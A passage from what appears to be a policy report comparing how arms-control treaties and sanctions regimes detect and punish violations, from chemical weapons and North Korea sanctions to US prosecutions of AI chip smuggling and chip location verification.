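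Milder procedures have worked little better. Members can ask one another for an explanation, and the convention gives them ten days to reply. In July 2026 Russia's envoy complained that Germany and other Western countries had not answered its questions about alleged chemical incidents in Ukraine, according to Mail.ru. Britain accuses Russia of using riot-control agents, such as tear gas, against Ukrainian troops, which the convention forbids. Britain has asked for the OPCW to identify the attackers there too.

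### What the OPCW added

The biggest improvement was in removing weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention required Syria to declare its chemical weapons and give them up, which the Geneva Protocol had not required of Iraq, and inspectors made sure the declared weapons were destroyed. Detection of attacks improved less. A few borrowed specialists had been enough to prove that gas was being used in Iran, because the Iranian government gave them access. OPCW teams could also investigate attacks in rebel-held parts of Syria, often by interviewing survivors in neighbouring countries, but they were no more able than the earlier specialists to search an army base without permission.

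Attribution became more exact in Syria, where the joint inquiry and its successor traced particular attacks to particular air force units. The UN specialists of the 1980s had an easier question, because only two armies were fighting and the victims were Iran's own soldiers. In Syria, the government and the rebels blamed each other. Most OPCW members were persuaded by the findings and acted, but not Syria or Russia, which repeatedly denied that the government had used gas, according to L'Orient Today. In June 2026, after hidden weapons were found, Russia's delegate said the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to Eurasia Review's *Syria*.

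Gas attacks were punished hardly more after the OPCW was set up than before. The Security Council penalized neither Iraq nor Syria for using gas, and the OPCW's own penalty was to suspend Syria's voting rights.

The Iraqi and Syrian cases differ in too many ways to credit the inspectors with all of the improvement. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans possession, which the Geneva Protocol does not, so part of the gain came from a stricter rule. Iraq also had the backing of several major powers, whereas only Russia and Iran gave Assad substantial help. The declared Syrian chemicals might have stayed in Syria if the United States had not threatened to bomb.

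A compliance body also needs money, so members who cannot veto the OPCW's work can still weaken it by paying late. About a quarter of its budget for 2026, some €20 million, had not arrived by late November. Its director-general asked every department to pause operational work from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

### The UN panel on North Korea

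The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test. By the end of 2017 the sanctions had banned its arms trade and most of its exports, limited its fuel imports, and required every country to send North Korean workers home by 2019. They bind all UN members, and most violations involve someone outside North Korea, such as a port operator who unloads its coal or a factory owner who hires its workers. A monitor therefore needs other governments' cooperation more than access to North Korea.

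In 2009 the Council created a Panel of Experts to investigate. It grew to eight people, including one from each of the Council's five permanent members, and reported twice a year. The experts could ask any government to explain a suspicious shipment, but they could not compel anyone to answer. They could also examine seized goods with the holder's permission.

The process worked well in 2013, when Panama stopped a North Korean ship carrying Cuban missile parts and fighter jets under sacks of sugar. Panel members examined the cargo and traced the violation to a North Korean shipping company. In 2014 the Council's sanctions committee, which includes Russia and China, put the company on the UN blacklist.

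By 2018 this cooperation was breaking down. The American ambassador to the UN accused Russia of pressing the panel to alter a report on Russian violations. Because the experts tried to agree on each report, the Russian or Chinese member could delay or soften a finding about his own country.

Russia then began buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. On 28 March 2024 it vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the 15 Council members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the sanctions themselves should have an expiry date. In its final weeks, the panel sent experts to Kharkiv, Ukraine. They concluded from debris that a missile fired at the city was North Korean. The panel closed on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

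### Eleven governments take over

In October 2024, 11 governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). They are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. The team has published three main reports.

| | UN Panel of Experts, 2009–2024 | Monitoring team, since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Up to eight experts, including a Russian and a Chinese | 11 governments, all American allies or partners |
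| Access | UN mandate to question any government; visits with consent | Members' own intelligence and public sources |
| Output | Two reports a year on all the sanctions | Three reports in two years, each on one subject |
| Acceptance | UN status, though Russia and China disputed findings | No UN status; North Korea and Russia call it illegal |

The first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, that October, dealt with hackers and with programmers who work abroad under false identities. It estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency from January to September 2025, including $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit (Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*). The United States later put the total for the year at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of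 State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), appeared in September. It estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, mostly China and Russia, and earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It also describes how Russia admits workers on student visas and employs some of them to build military drones. A Russian member of the old panel would probably have fought to remove these passages.

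The team sent advance notice to 35 countries, nearly all those it planned to mention, so that they could respond. The report includes replies that contained new information or described action against the workers. This process gives governments outside the team some reason to cooperate, much as the UN panel's letters did, but the letters now come from a group that those governments never agreed to answer to.

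### What changed without the panel

Losing the panel does not seem to have harmed detection much. Governments such as the United States and South Korea had supplied much of the panel's evidence, and they still collect it. The panel's last full report, in March 2024, covered suspected thefts of about $3 billion in cryptocurrency between 2017 and 2023, so the new team is investigating activity that was already known. Cryptocurrency thefts are also relatively easy to notice, since the victims lose money and the transactions are public. The estimate of workers has a wide range because there is no similar evidence for them.

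However, each of the new team's reports covers only one subject, while the panel reviewed shipping, finance, weapons and trade every six months. A smuggling route that does not interest the 11 governments could go unnoticed for years.

Attribution has suffered more. TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia* reports that North Korea's foreign ministry called the team a "bogus group" after its first report. The ministry would have denied any monitor's findings, as it denied the panel's. Governments of countries that host North Korean workers or buy North Korean goods are a more important audience. UN findings came from a body that had included Russia and China, while the new team's findings come from one side in a dispute, and much of the underlying intelligence is secret.

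There are few signs so far that the team has won support from non-member governments. In late October 2026, its 11 members and the European Union issued a joint statement supporting its findings and the enforcement of sanctions (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)). The EU was the only signatory from outside the team, and four of the team's members belong to the EU.

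The team's members do not consider it an adequate replacement either. In a September statement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), they urged the Security Council to restore the panel to its former strength and structure.

The end of the panel made the least difference to punishment, because the Council had imposed no new sanctions on North Korea since December 2017. In May 2022, while the panel was still at work, Russia and China vetoed further sanctions over missile tests. The Council's sanctions committee still exists, but the Council had not yet appointed this year's chair, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The United States, Australia and the EU imposed their own sanctions in October. These can freeze assets in Western banks, but they have much less effect on a factory in Russia that pays its workers in roubles.

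It is hard to measure how much the panel helped enforce the sanctions, because Russia changed sides. After 2022 Russia had a strong reason both to break the sanctions and to end the monitoring. Violations might have increased just as much if the panel had survived, because Russia, which was hiring North Korean workers and buying North Korean weapons, could still have vetoed every penalty. The panel had been most useful in cases such as the ship in Panama, when no permanent member of the Security Council had much to lose from its findings.

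## What the records have in common and where they differ

In most of these fields, outsiders suspected violations long before they could prove them, and they seldom punished anyone afterwards. The table compares the six records, with chemical weapons and the North Korea sanctions on separate lines. Proof counts as accepted once the violator admits the violation, or once a court, an international team or a group of governments confirms it.

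| Record | What was banned | How visible from outside | Who detected violations | Years from violation to accepted proof | Penalty imposed | Whether conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes | Atrocities, mainly against civilians | Killings often, orders rarely | Survivors, witnesses, investigators | More than 7 without a verdict (Duterte) | Custody for about a third of those charged | Disputed; fewer killings by governments that joined the court |
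| State hacking | Theft of trade secrets and other attacks on companies | Only in victims' networks | Security companies, American agencies | Up to 12 (Cloudhopper) | Arrest of 6% of those charged; some sanctions | Chinese commercial theft fell from 2014 and revived by late 2017 |
| Biological weapons | Germs and toxins for hostile purposes | Hardly at all | Defectors; one accident | 13 (Sverdlovsk) | None | Only as the Soviet Union collapsed |
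| Nuclear limits | Launchers and warheads above a number; some missiles and radars | Silos and radars clearly, warheads barely | The rival's satellites and inspectors | 6 from discovery (Krasnoyarsk); over 4 (9M729 missile) | Refusal of new agreements; end of the INF Treaty | Radar dismantled, missile kept |
| Landmines | Antipersonnel mines | Use through casualties, stocks hardly | Campaigners, deminers, journalists | 2 (Yemen) | None | 55 million mines destroyed; Ukraine uses them and five states left |
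| Chemical weapons | Use since 1925, possession since 1997 | Attacks clearly, stocks hardly | UN specialists, OPCW | About 3 (Iraq); under 1 to 3 for attacks in Syria, almost 13 for its hidden stocks | None on Iraq during the war; loss of votes and American air strikes for Syria | Declared stocks destroyed, attacks continued |
| North Korea sanctions | Arms trade, most exports, work abroad | Ships and large thefts partly | UN panel, then 11 governments | About 1 (ship in Panama) | Blacklisting and frozen assets | Little; Russia began buying its weapons |

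These delays come from well-known cases and are not averages, but they suggest that the location of the evidence mattered more than whether an inspectorate existed. Panama held the North Korean ship, and Iran let UN specialists examine its wounded soldiers, so proof came fairly quickly. The Soviet government controlled Sverdlovsk and Assad controlled his depots, and both kept their secrets for about 13 years, although only Syria had inspectors.

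Inspectors sometimes confirm violations that others exposed first. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five arms control and export control arrangements and concluded that inspection powers have been vital to the IAEA and the OPCW. They also recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The IAEA then inspected, found Iran in violation and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

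Formal penalties had little to do with the clearest changes in conduct. Moscow gave up its radar, and Chinese commercial hacking fell for two years, while each government still wanted something from Washington. The Chinese decline may have had other causes.

### Who inspects whom

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used it to examine 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They distinguished inspection by the parties themselves, by an organisation that the treaty creates, and by an existing organisation.

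In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, institutions provided the inspectors for 47.4% of the mechanisms, compared with 4.9% in bilateral treaties. This is partly because mutual inspection is harder to organise among many governments. If all 162 members of the Mine Ban Treaty inspected one another, there would be 13,041 pairs to organise. A neutral organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

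Legal protection for satellites and other national technical means is more heavily bilateral. The count found all ten clauses against interfering with them, and all seven bans on concealment, in treaties between two states. It seems to have missed at least one multilateral treaty. Article XV of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, contains both promises. A group of states can therefore agree to protect one another's satellites, but they would have few treaties to copy.

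Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors from the parties. A permanent organisation can run such equipment for decades, and a government may not want a rival's cameras recording in its factories all year.

According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, this analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and the centre's papers introducing the database are forthcoming. The analysis counts the mechanisms that treaties provide for, so it is little evidence of whether anyone used inspections or whether they worked. The right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention would count as a mechanism, although no member is known to have requested one.

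*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), from the same event, covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a procedure for raising concerns. There were 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

Wan and colleagues define verified compliance as checking by an independent body, but their examples include the INF and START treaties, under which rivals inspected each other. They argue that verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. The need for vulnerability is plausible, but the need for trust is less so, since the United States signed the INF Treaty in 1987 while accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the ABM Treaty at Krasnoyarsk. Low trust was a good reason to insist on inspectors.

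### Rules that only the enemy can enforce

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow studied how states behave, which counting treaty clauses cannot show. In the setting he studied, a state's main fear was what its enemy would do in return. He used the dataset from Morrow and Jo's *Compliance with the Laws of War* (2006), which covers the 20th-century wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. It records how each state treated each enemy on nine issues. One case is France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. Researchers read histories and press reports and scored how serious and how frequent the violations were.

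Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of his later book, gives detailed results. Of 947 cases, 41% showed full compliance and 32% high compliance, meaning that violations were minor or infrequent. Another 21% showed low compliance, and in 6% the state ignored the rule. He left out declarations of war when he ranked the issues, because a victim cannot answer that violation in kind. From best to worst, the other eight were:

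1. chemical and biological weapons
2. ceasefires
3. conduct at sea
4. aerial bombing
5. protection of cultural property
6. treatment of the wounded
7. prisoners of war
8. treatment of civilians

Morrow explains this order by the number of people who can break each rule. Any soldier can shoot a prisoner or rob a farmer, but he cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it. When individuals can break a rule on their own, the enemy struggles to tell an isolated crime from a policy and may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply. By this logic, a limit on AI training should hold better than a ban on misuse.

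Chemical weapons rank first partly because of how compliance was scored. Morrow and Jo counted a state as fully compliant if the specialist literature reported no use, and they assumed that any state could have acquired the weapons. A country that never owned chemical weapons therefore counts as having obeyed the rule.

The two sides in a war tended to comply with the rules to a similar degree. Morrow made 1,066 comparisons, counting each pair of enemies twice, once from each side. The two sides had the same level of compliance in 580 comparisons and were more than one level apart in only 76. Restraint towards an enemy that broke a rule massively was very rare, and mostly occurred when the victim could not retaliate.

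This reciprocity was 28% to 162% stronger when both sides had ratified the treaty than when only one or neither had. If the enemy went from full compliance to ignoring the rule, a state's own compliance fell by about one level, such as from high to low. Joint ratification may also prevent the first violation. On the four issues with the least scope for crimes by individuals, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases where both had ratified and 37% where neither had. A state's own ratification was associated with better conduct among democracies but made little difference among other governments.

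An average measure of this kind of reciprocity does not separate mutual compliance from mutual abuse, because two armies that both murder prisoners match each other as closely as two that both feed them. Retaliation upholds a rule if the fear of it prevents the first violation, but otherwise it adds a second set of victims. Morrow acknowledges that his data cannot show how often this fear prevents violations, because two sides that comply might have done so anyway.

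Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard the causes are to separate. About 4% of captured Western soldiers died in German camps, compared with 57% of Soviet ones. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's 2014 book, presents this as the clearest illustration of joint ratification, since the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties and the Soviet Union had not. But the Nazis regarded Slavs as subhuman, which could account for much of the difference whatever treaties applied. Chilton also points out that the data cover only wars between states, while most wars are now civil wars.

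### Four conditions for success without a compliance body

Most obviously, a rule is easier to enforce when outsiders can see what it bans. Soviet officials could argue about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar but not about its existence or position, so the dispute was narrow from the start. But visibility alone can achieve little. Everyone knew by 1986 that Iraq was responsible for gas attacks, but no government with the power to punish Iraq wanted to, and the attacks continued. Visibility is also not always necessary. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention probably comply with its ban even though nobody can check.

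A victim's ability to retaliate in kind seems to have helped limit nuclear warheads, since either side could have loaded more if the other had. For this to work, Posner explains in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, retaliation has to hurt the violator more than the violation helps it in the meantime. A state that would rather have no rule will break it anyway, as Russia seems to have done with the 9M729 missile. Another example is the First World War, when Germany and Britain could each answer gas with gas, and both did so on a scale far beyond what Morrow's statistical model predicted.

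Pressure can also work when the target needs something the enforcer controls. In 2015, when Xi wanted a successful summit and Chinese companies faced possible sanctions, he made a promise that a year of criminal charges had not produced. Ukraine fits this condition least well. It depends on money and weapons from members of the Mine Ban Treaty, but it still makes and lays mines. Its supporters will not abandon a country under invasion over mines. In 2018 the US Treasury blocked sanctions on Chinese hacking companies to protect trade talks. The enforcer must therefore be able to accept the consequences of withholding what the target needs.

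An enforcer must also deliver what it promised in return for compliance. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran kept complying at first, then gradually stopped as the sanctions grew heavier.

The last condition is that the target gains little by cheating. Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, expresses the temptation in a formal model of a war fought as a series of battles. Leaving aside any agreement with the enemy, a government orders violations when

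r × (W − L) > d

where W is the value of its position in the war if it wins the next battle, L is the value if it loses, r is how much the violations raise its chance of winning that battle, and d is what they cost it. If violations add ten percentage points to the chance of winning, the government breaks the rule whenever the cost is less than a tenth of what is at stake. The stake is largest for the side closest to final victory, which also has the least reason to fear retaliation.

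Extra warheads added so little to the huge American and Russian arsenals that r was close to zero. But Moscow's nuclear weapons also left it little obvious need for biological weapons, and it built a biological programme anyway. The gain that matters is the one the violator expects, and outsiders can easily misjudge it.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This is a bad sign for any limit on frontier AI. Governments that gave up biological weapons still had bombs, but a government that regards advanced AI as decisive may see no substitute for it.

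The nuclear limits came closest to meeting all four conditions. That may be why they lasted so long, but it also makes it hard to tell which condition was responsible.

### Prosecuting people and checking states

A prosecution targets individuals, usually years after the crime. It can put a few of them in jail and make others more cautious, but it doesn't reassure a rival, because no government would give up a weapon on the chance that a foreign officer who broke the same rule might one day be arrested while travelling abroad.

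Mutual verification is meant to influence governments while they are still deciding whether to comply, but it doesn't punish violators. If it works, a violator has less time to benefit, and a government that would prefer to comply has less reason to fear that it is the only one doing so. A 1991 visit to American laboratories reassured the Soviet germ scientist Ken Alibek in this way.

Morrow's data suggest where prosecution and inspection are each weakest. When individual soldiers committed the violations, their state's overall compliance was still high in about two-thirds of cases. When the violations were state policy, compliance was low or absent in nearly three-fifths of cases. The worst violations thus tended to come from governments, which can shield their own people from arrest. Prosecution is better suited to people whose government will not protect them, or no longer can. Inspectors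 are of little use against a lone criminal, who has signed no agreement and declared no sites to inspect.

The two methods can also interfere with each other. The Soviet-American commission settled disputes in private during the 1970s, which let each side correct a mistake without publicly admitting it. An indictment publicly accuses a government's agents, and the government usually responds with a denial that it then has to maintain. Fear of arrest kept Joseph Kony from signing a peace agreement. A state that wanted to inspect a rival's laboratories would probably have to be careful about charging the officials who could grant access.

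### How much six records can prove

These records are prominent cases rather than a random sample, and they leave out violations that stayed hidden, so detection looks better than it was. They are not independent, because Russia or the Soviet Union appears in every one as a suspect, a violator or the protector of one. States also choose which treaties to join, so good compliance may mean that members had little temptation to cheat.

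The number would be too small even for a perfect sample. Suppose that some pattern held in six out of six independent cases, chosen at random. At the usual 95% level of confidence, it could still fail in up to 39% of all cases, because

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and six records can cover at most six of those combinations. The conditions also came from these records, so their fit with the records is not an independent test.

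A single counterexample can refute the claim that a condition is always enough for success. Iraq's gas attacks show that visibility is not always enough, and the 9M729 missile shows the same for the power to retaliate. Six records are too few to show how much each condition adds to the chance of success.

Morrow's hundreds of cases provide stronger evidence for reciprocity, but they concern armies in open war, where the victim of a violation usually knows about it at once. A rival may not notice a secret laboratory or data centre until the work there is finished, and the evidence on violations of that kind still comes from only a few cases.

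## Prosecuting the smuggling of AI chips

American prosecutors are already enforcing something close to a limit on frontier AI training. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and people who smuggle them can go to prison. The controls limit who may own the chips for a training run, not how large the run can be. They are still the closest existing test of whether criminal law can hold back a country's AI developers. China never agreed to the controls, and much of the evasion goes through traders in third countries, as with the sanctions on North Korea.

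### What the controls cover in December 2026

The controls have changed often. In 2023 officials tightened them to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from designing products that fell just below the limits. In December 2025 President Trump let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. In January its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. Under the rule's conditions, a company's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to American customers.

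The administration approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. A licence only permits a sale, so fewer may have arrived. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Trump says he wants to keep Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips out of China.

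For more than two years, companies in Singapore and several other countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, which made it convenient to route chips to China through these countries. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers. They also need one for the United Arab Emirates unless the deal involves only approved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

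### How Commerce and Justice divide the work

BIS issues licences, checks what buyers do with the chips, and can fine or blacklist companies. The Justice Department brings the criminal cases, often with help from the FBI and Homeland Security investigators.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, shows how a case passes from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the steps. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Commerce agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead. By mid-November 2026 it had announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Commerce blacklisted the company later that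 month.

The two departments said in a joint statement on the case that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

### The main cases

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texan businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. Prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company, "SANDKYAN", and that the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer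 parts. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

The largest case involves Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder, and two other men with sending servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). In October agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles. He allegedly told manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, then had the servers sent on to China (Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026)). Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes a smaller case in Florida, where the alleged buyer was a front company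 called Janford Realtor.

| Case | Goods, as alleged | People charged | Outcome or last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | At least $160 million in H100 and H200 chips | Hsu in Texas, Benlin Yuan in Virginia, Fanyue Gong in New York | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; Yuan and Gong were in custody that December |
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion in servers ordered, at least $510 million diverted | Liaw in California, Steven Chang in Taiwan, the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun | Sun pleaded guilty, with sentencing due in September 2027; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
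| Earthmade, Los Angeles | More than $300 million in servers | Lui in California | Arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Hundreds of Nvidia chips and ten supercomputers | Two Americans and two Chinese nationals | One was under arrest in November 2025 |

Conspiring to break the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, but sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

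Other governments have begun to prosecute too. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). These cases matter because American police cannot make arrests in Taiwan or Singapore.

### What share of the smuggling the charges cover

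In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand (CNAS, 2023). CNAS later estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

More recently, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

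Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the shipments alleged in indictments and news reports, reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated claims, and then raised it on the assumption that about a quarter of all smuggling becomes public. This gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

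The four cases in the table can be compared with these totals. Epoch AI equates the full $2.5 billion Super Micro order with about 141,000 H100-equivalents. It puts Hsu's company at 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, and Janford at about 126 H100-equivalents. The Earthmade charges came after the estimate. One of Lui's orders priced 27 servers at $7.6 million, or about $35,000 a chip if each server held eight, so $300 million would have bought about 8,500. Together this makes roughly 151,000, and the share is

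151,000 / 660,000 ≈ 23%

The share is between 9% and 52%, depending on where the total falls in Epoch AI's range. Most of that share depends on an unproven allegation in the Super Micro case. If the only servers from that case to reach China were the $510 million worth that prosecutors explicitly say went there, the share falls to about 6%. Without the case, it is under 2%.

The 23% is also partly circular, because Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, a rate it took from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The black-market estimate does not depend on that assumption and gives almost the same share, 22%, but with a range from 7% to 66%. Prosecutors have probably charged people over a substantial minority of the smuggled chips, mainly because they found one very large scheme.

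### How diversion comes to light

Sales records alone are weak evidence of smuggling. Nvidia has attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, where customers use only 1% of its chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the other chips in those sales go straight to other countries, and most of that trade is legal.

Comparing the number of chips a company has imported with the number on its premises is more useful. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's own checks found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to a press report that Epoch AI quotes. The International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material in much the same way. The shortfall of about 50,000 chips does not prove that they went to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that Nvidia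 had found no such proof. He said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Inspectors can be fooled even when they get inside. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines. Running a program on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the trick more reliably than counting them.

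Commerce has little capacity for such checks. BIS has so few resources that it has found it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It has so few officers for so many countries that a smuggler may have to fool an inspector only once.

Tips could help make up for this, because smuggling requires warehouse workers, shippers and bankers who may talk. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House. Written records can also reveal smuggling. In the Earthmade case, prosecutors cite an email in which an alleged conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers in one order had gone to China.

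### Chips that report their location

A chip that could prove where it was would reduce the need for visits. In the method Transformer describes, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server then measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance d in kilometres is at most

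d = 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. If he disconnected the chip, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for government audits.

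The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, but Congress had yet to pass that bill. The act would do little about chips that smugglers have already taken to China, unless those chips can also be made to respond to location checks.

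### Renting chips in third countries

A tracking system would not flag chips that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese company rented them. Such rentals were generally legal until November 2026 (A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two large Chinese technology companies, trained AI models this way (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). The smuggling estimates exclude rented chips, so they understate how much computing power Chinese developers obtain despite the controls.

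The November rule partly closes the gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On 750 H100s, Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about four years, so the threshold is low enough to obstruct frontier training at any one data centre or group of linked ones.

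The rule also covers chips that a foreign data centre has already installed, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule regulates the transfer and use of the hardware, but it does not require a licence for the rental itself. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require one, but only the House has passed it (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

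Enforcement will depend heavily on foreign companies' customer records. It may also depend on what the chips are computing, because the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether they are ranking videos or training a language model.

### Higher costs for smugglers, little risk for buyers

Prosecutions have probably made smuggling more expensive. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and part of the difference compensates smugglers for the risk of arrest. Nvidia also refuses to repair smuggled servers. Epoch AI thinks the recent break-up of several large smuggling networks may have reduced the flow of chips. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), even a modest delay could matter in a race, and China's past smuggling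 of American technology rarely led to any penalty.

American police also find chip smugglers easier to catch than state hackers. Six of the seven people charged in the Houston, New York and Los Angeles cases have come within reach of American courts, compared with 6% of the foreigners charged with hacking for governments. This is because a smuggler usually needs someone who can buy servers from an American manufacturer, while a hacker can work from Shanghai.

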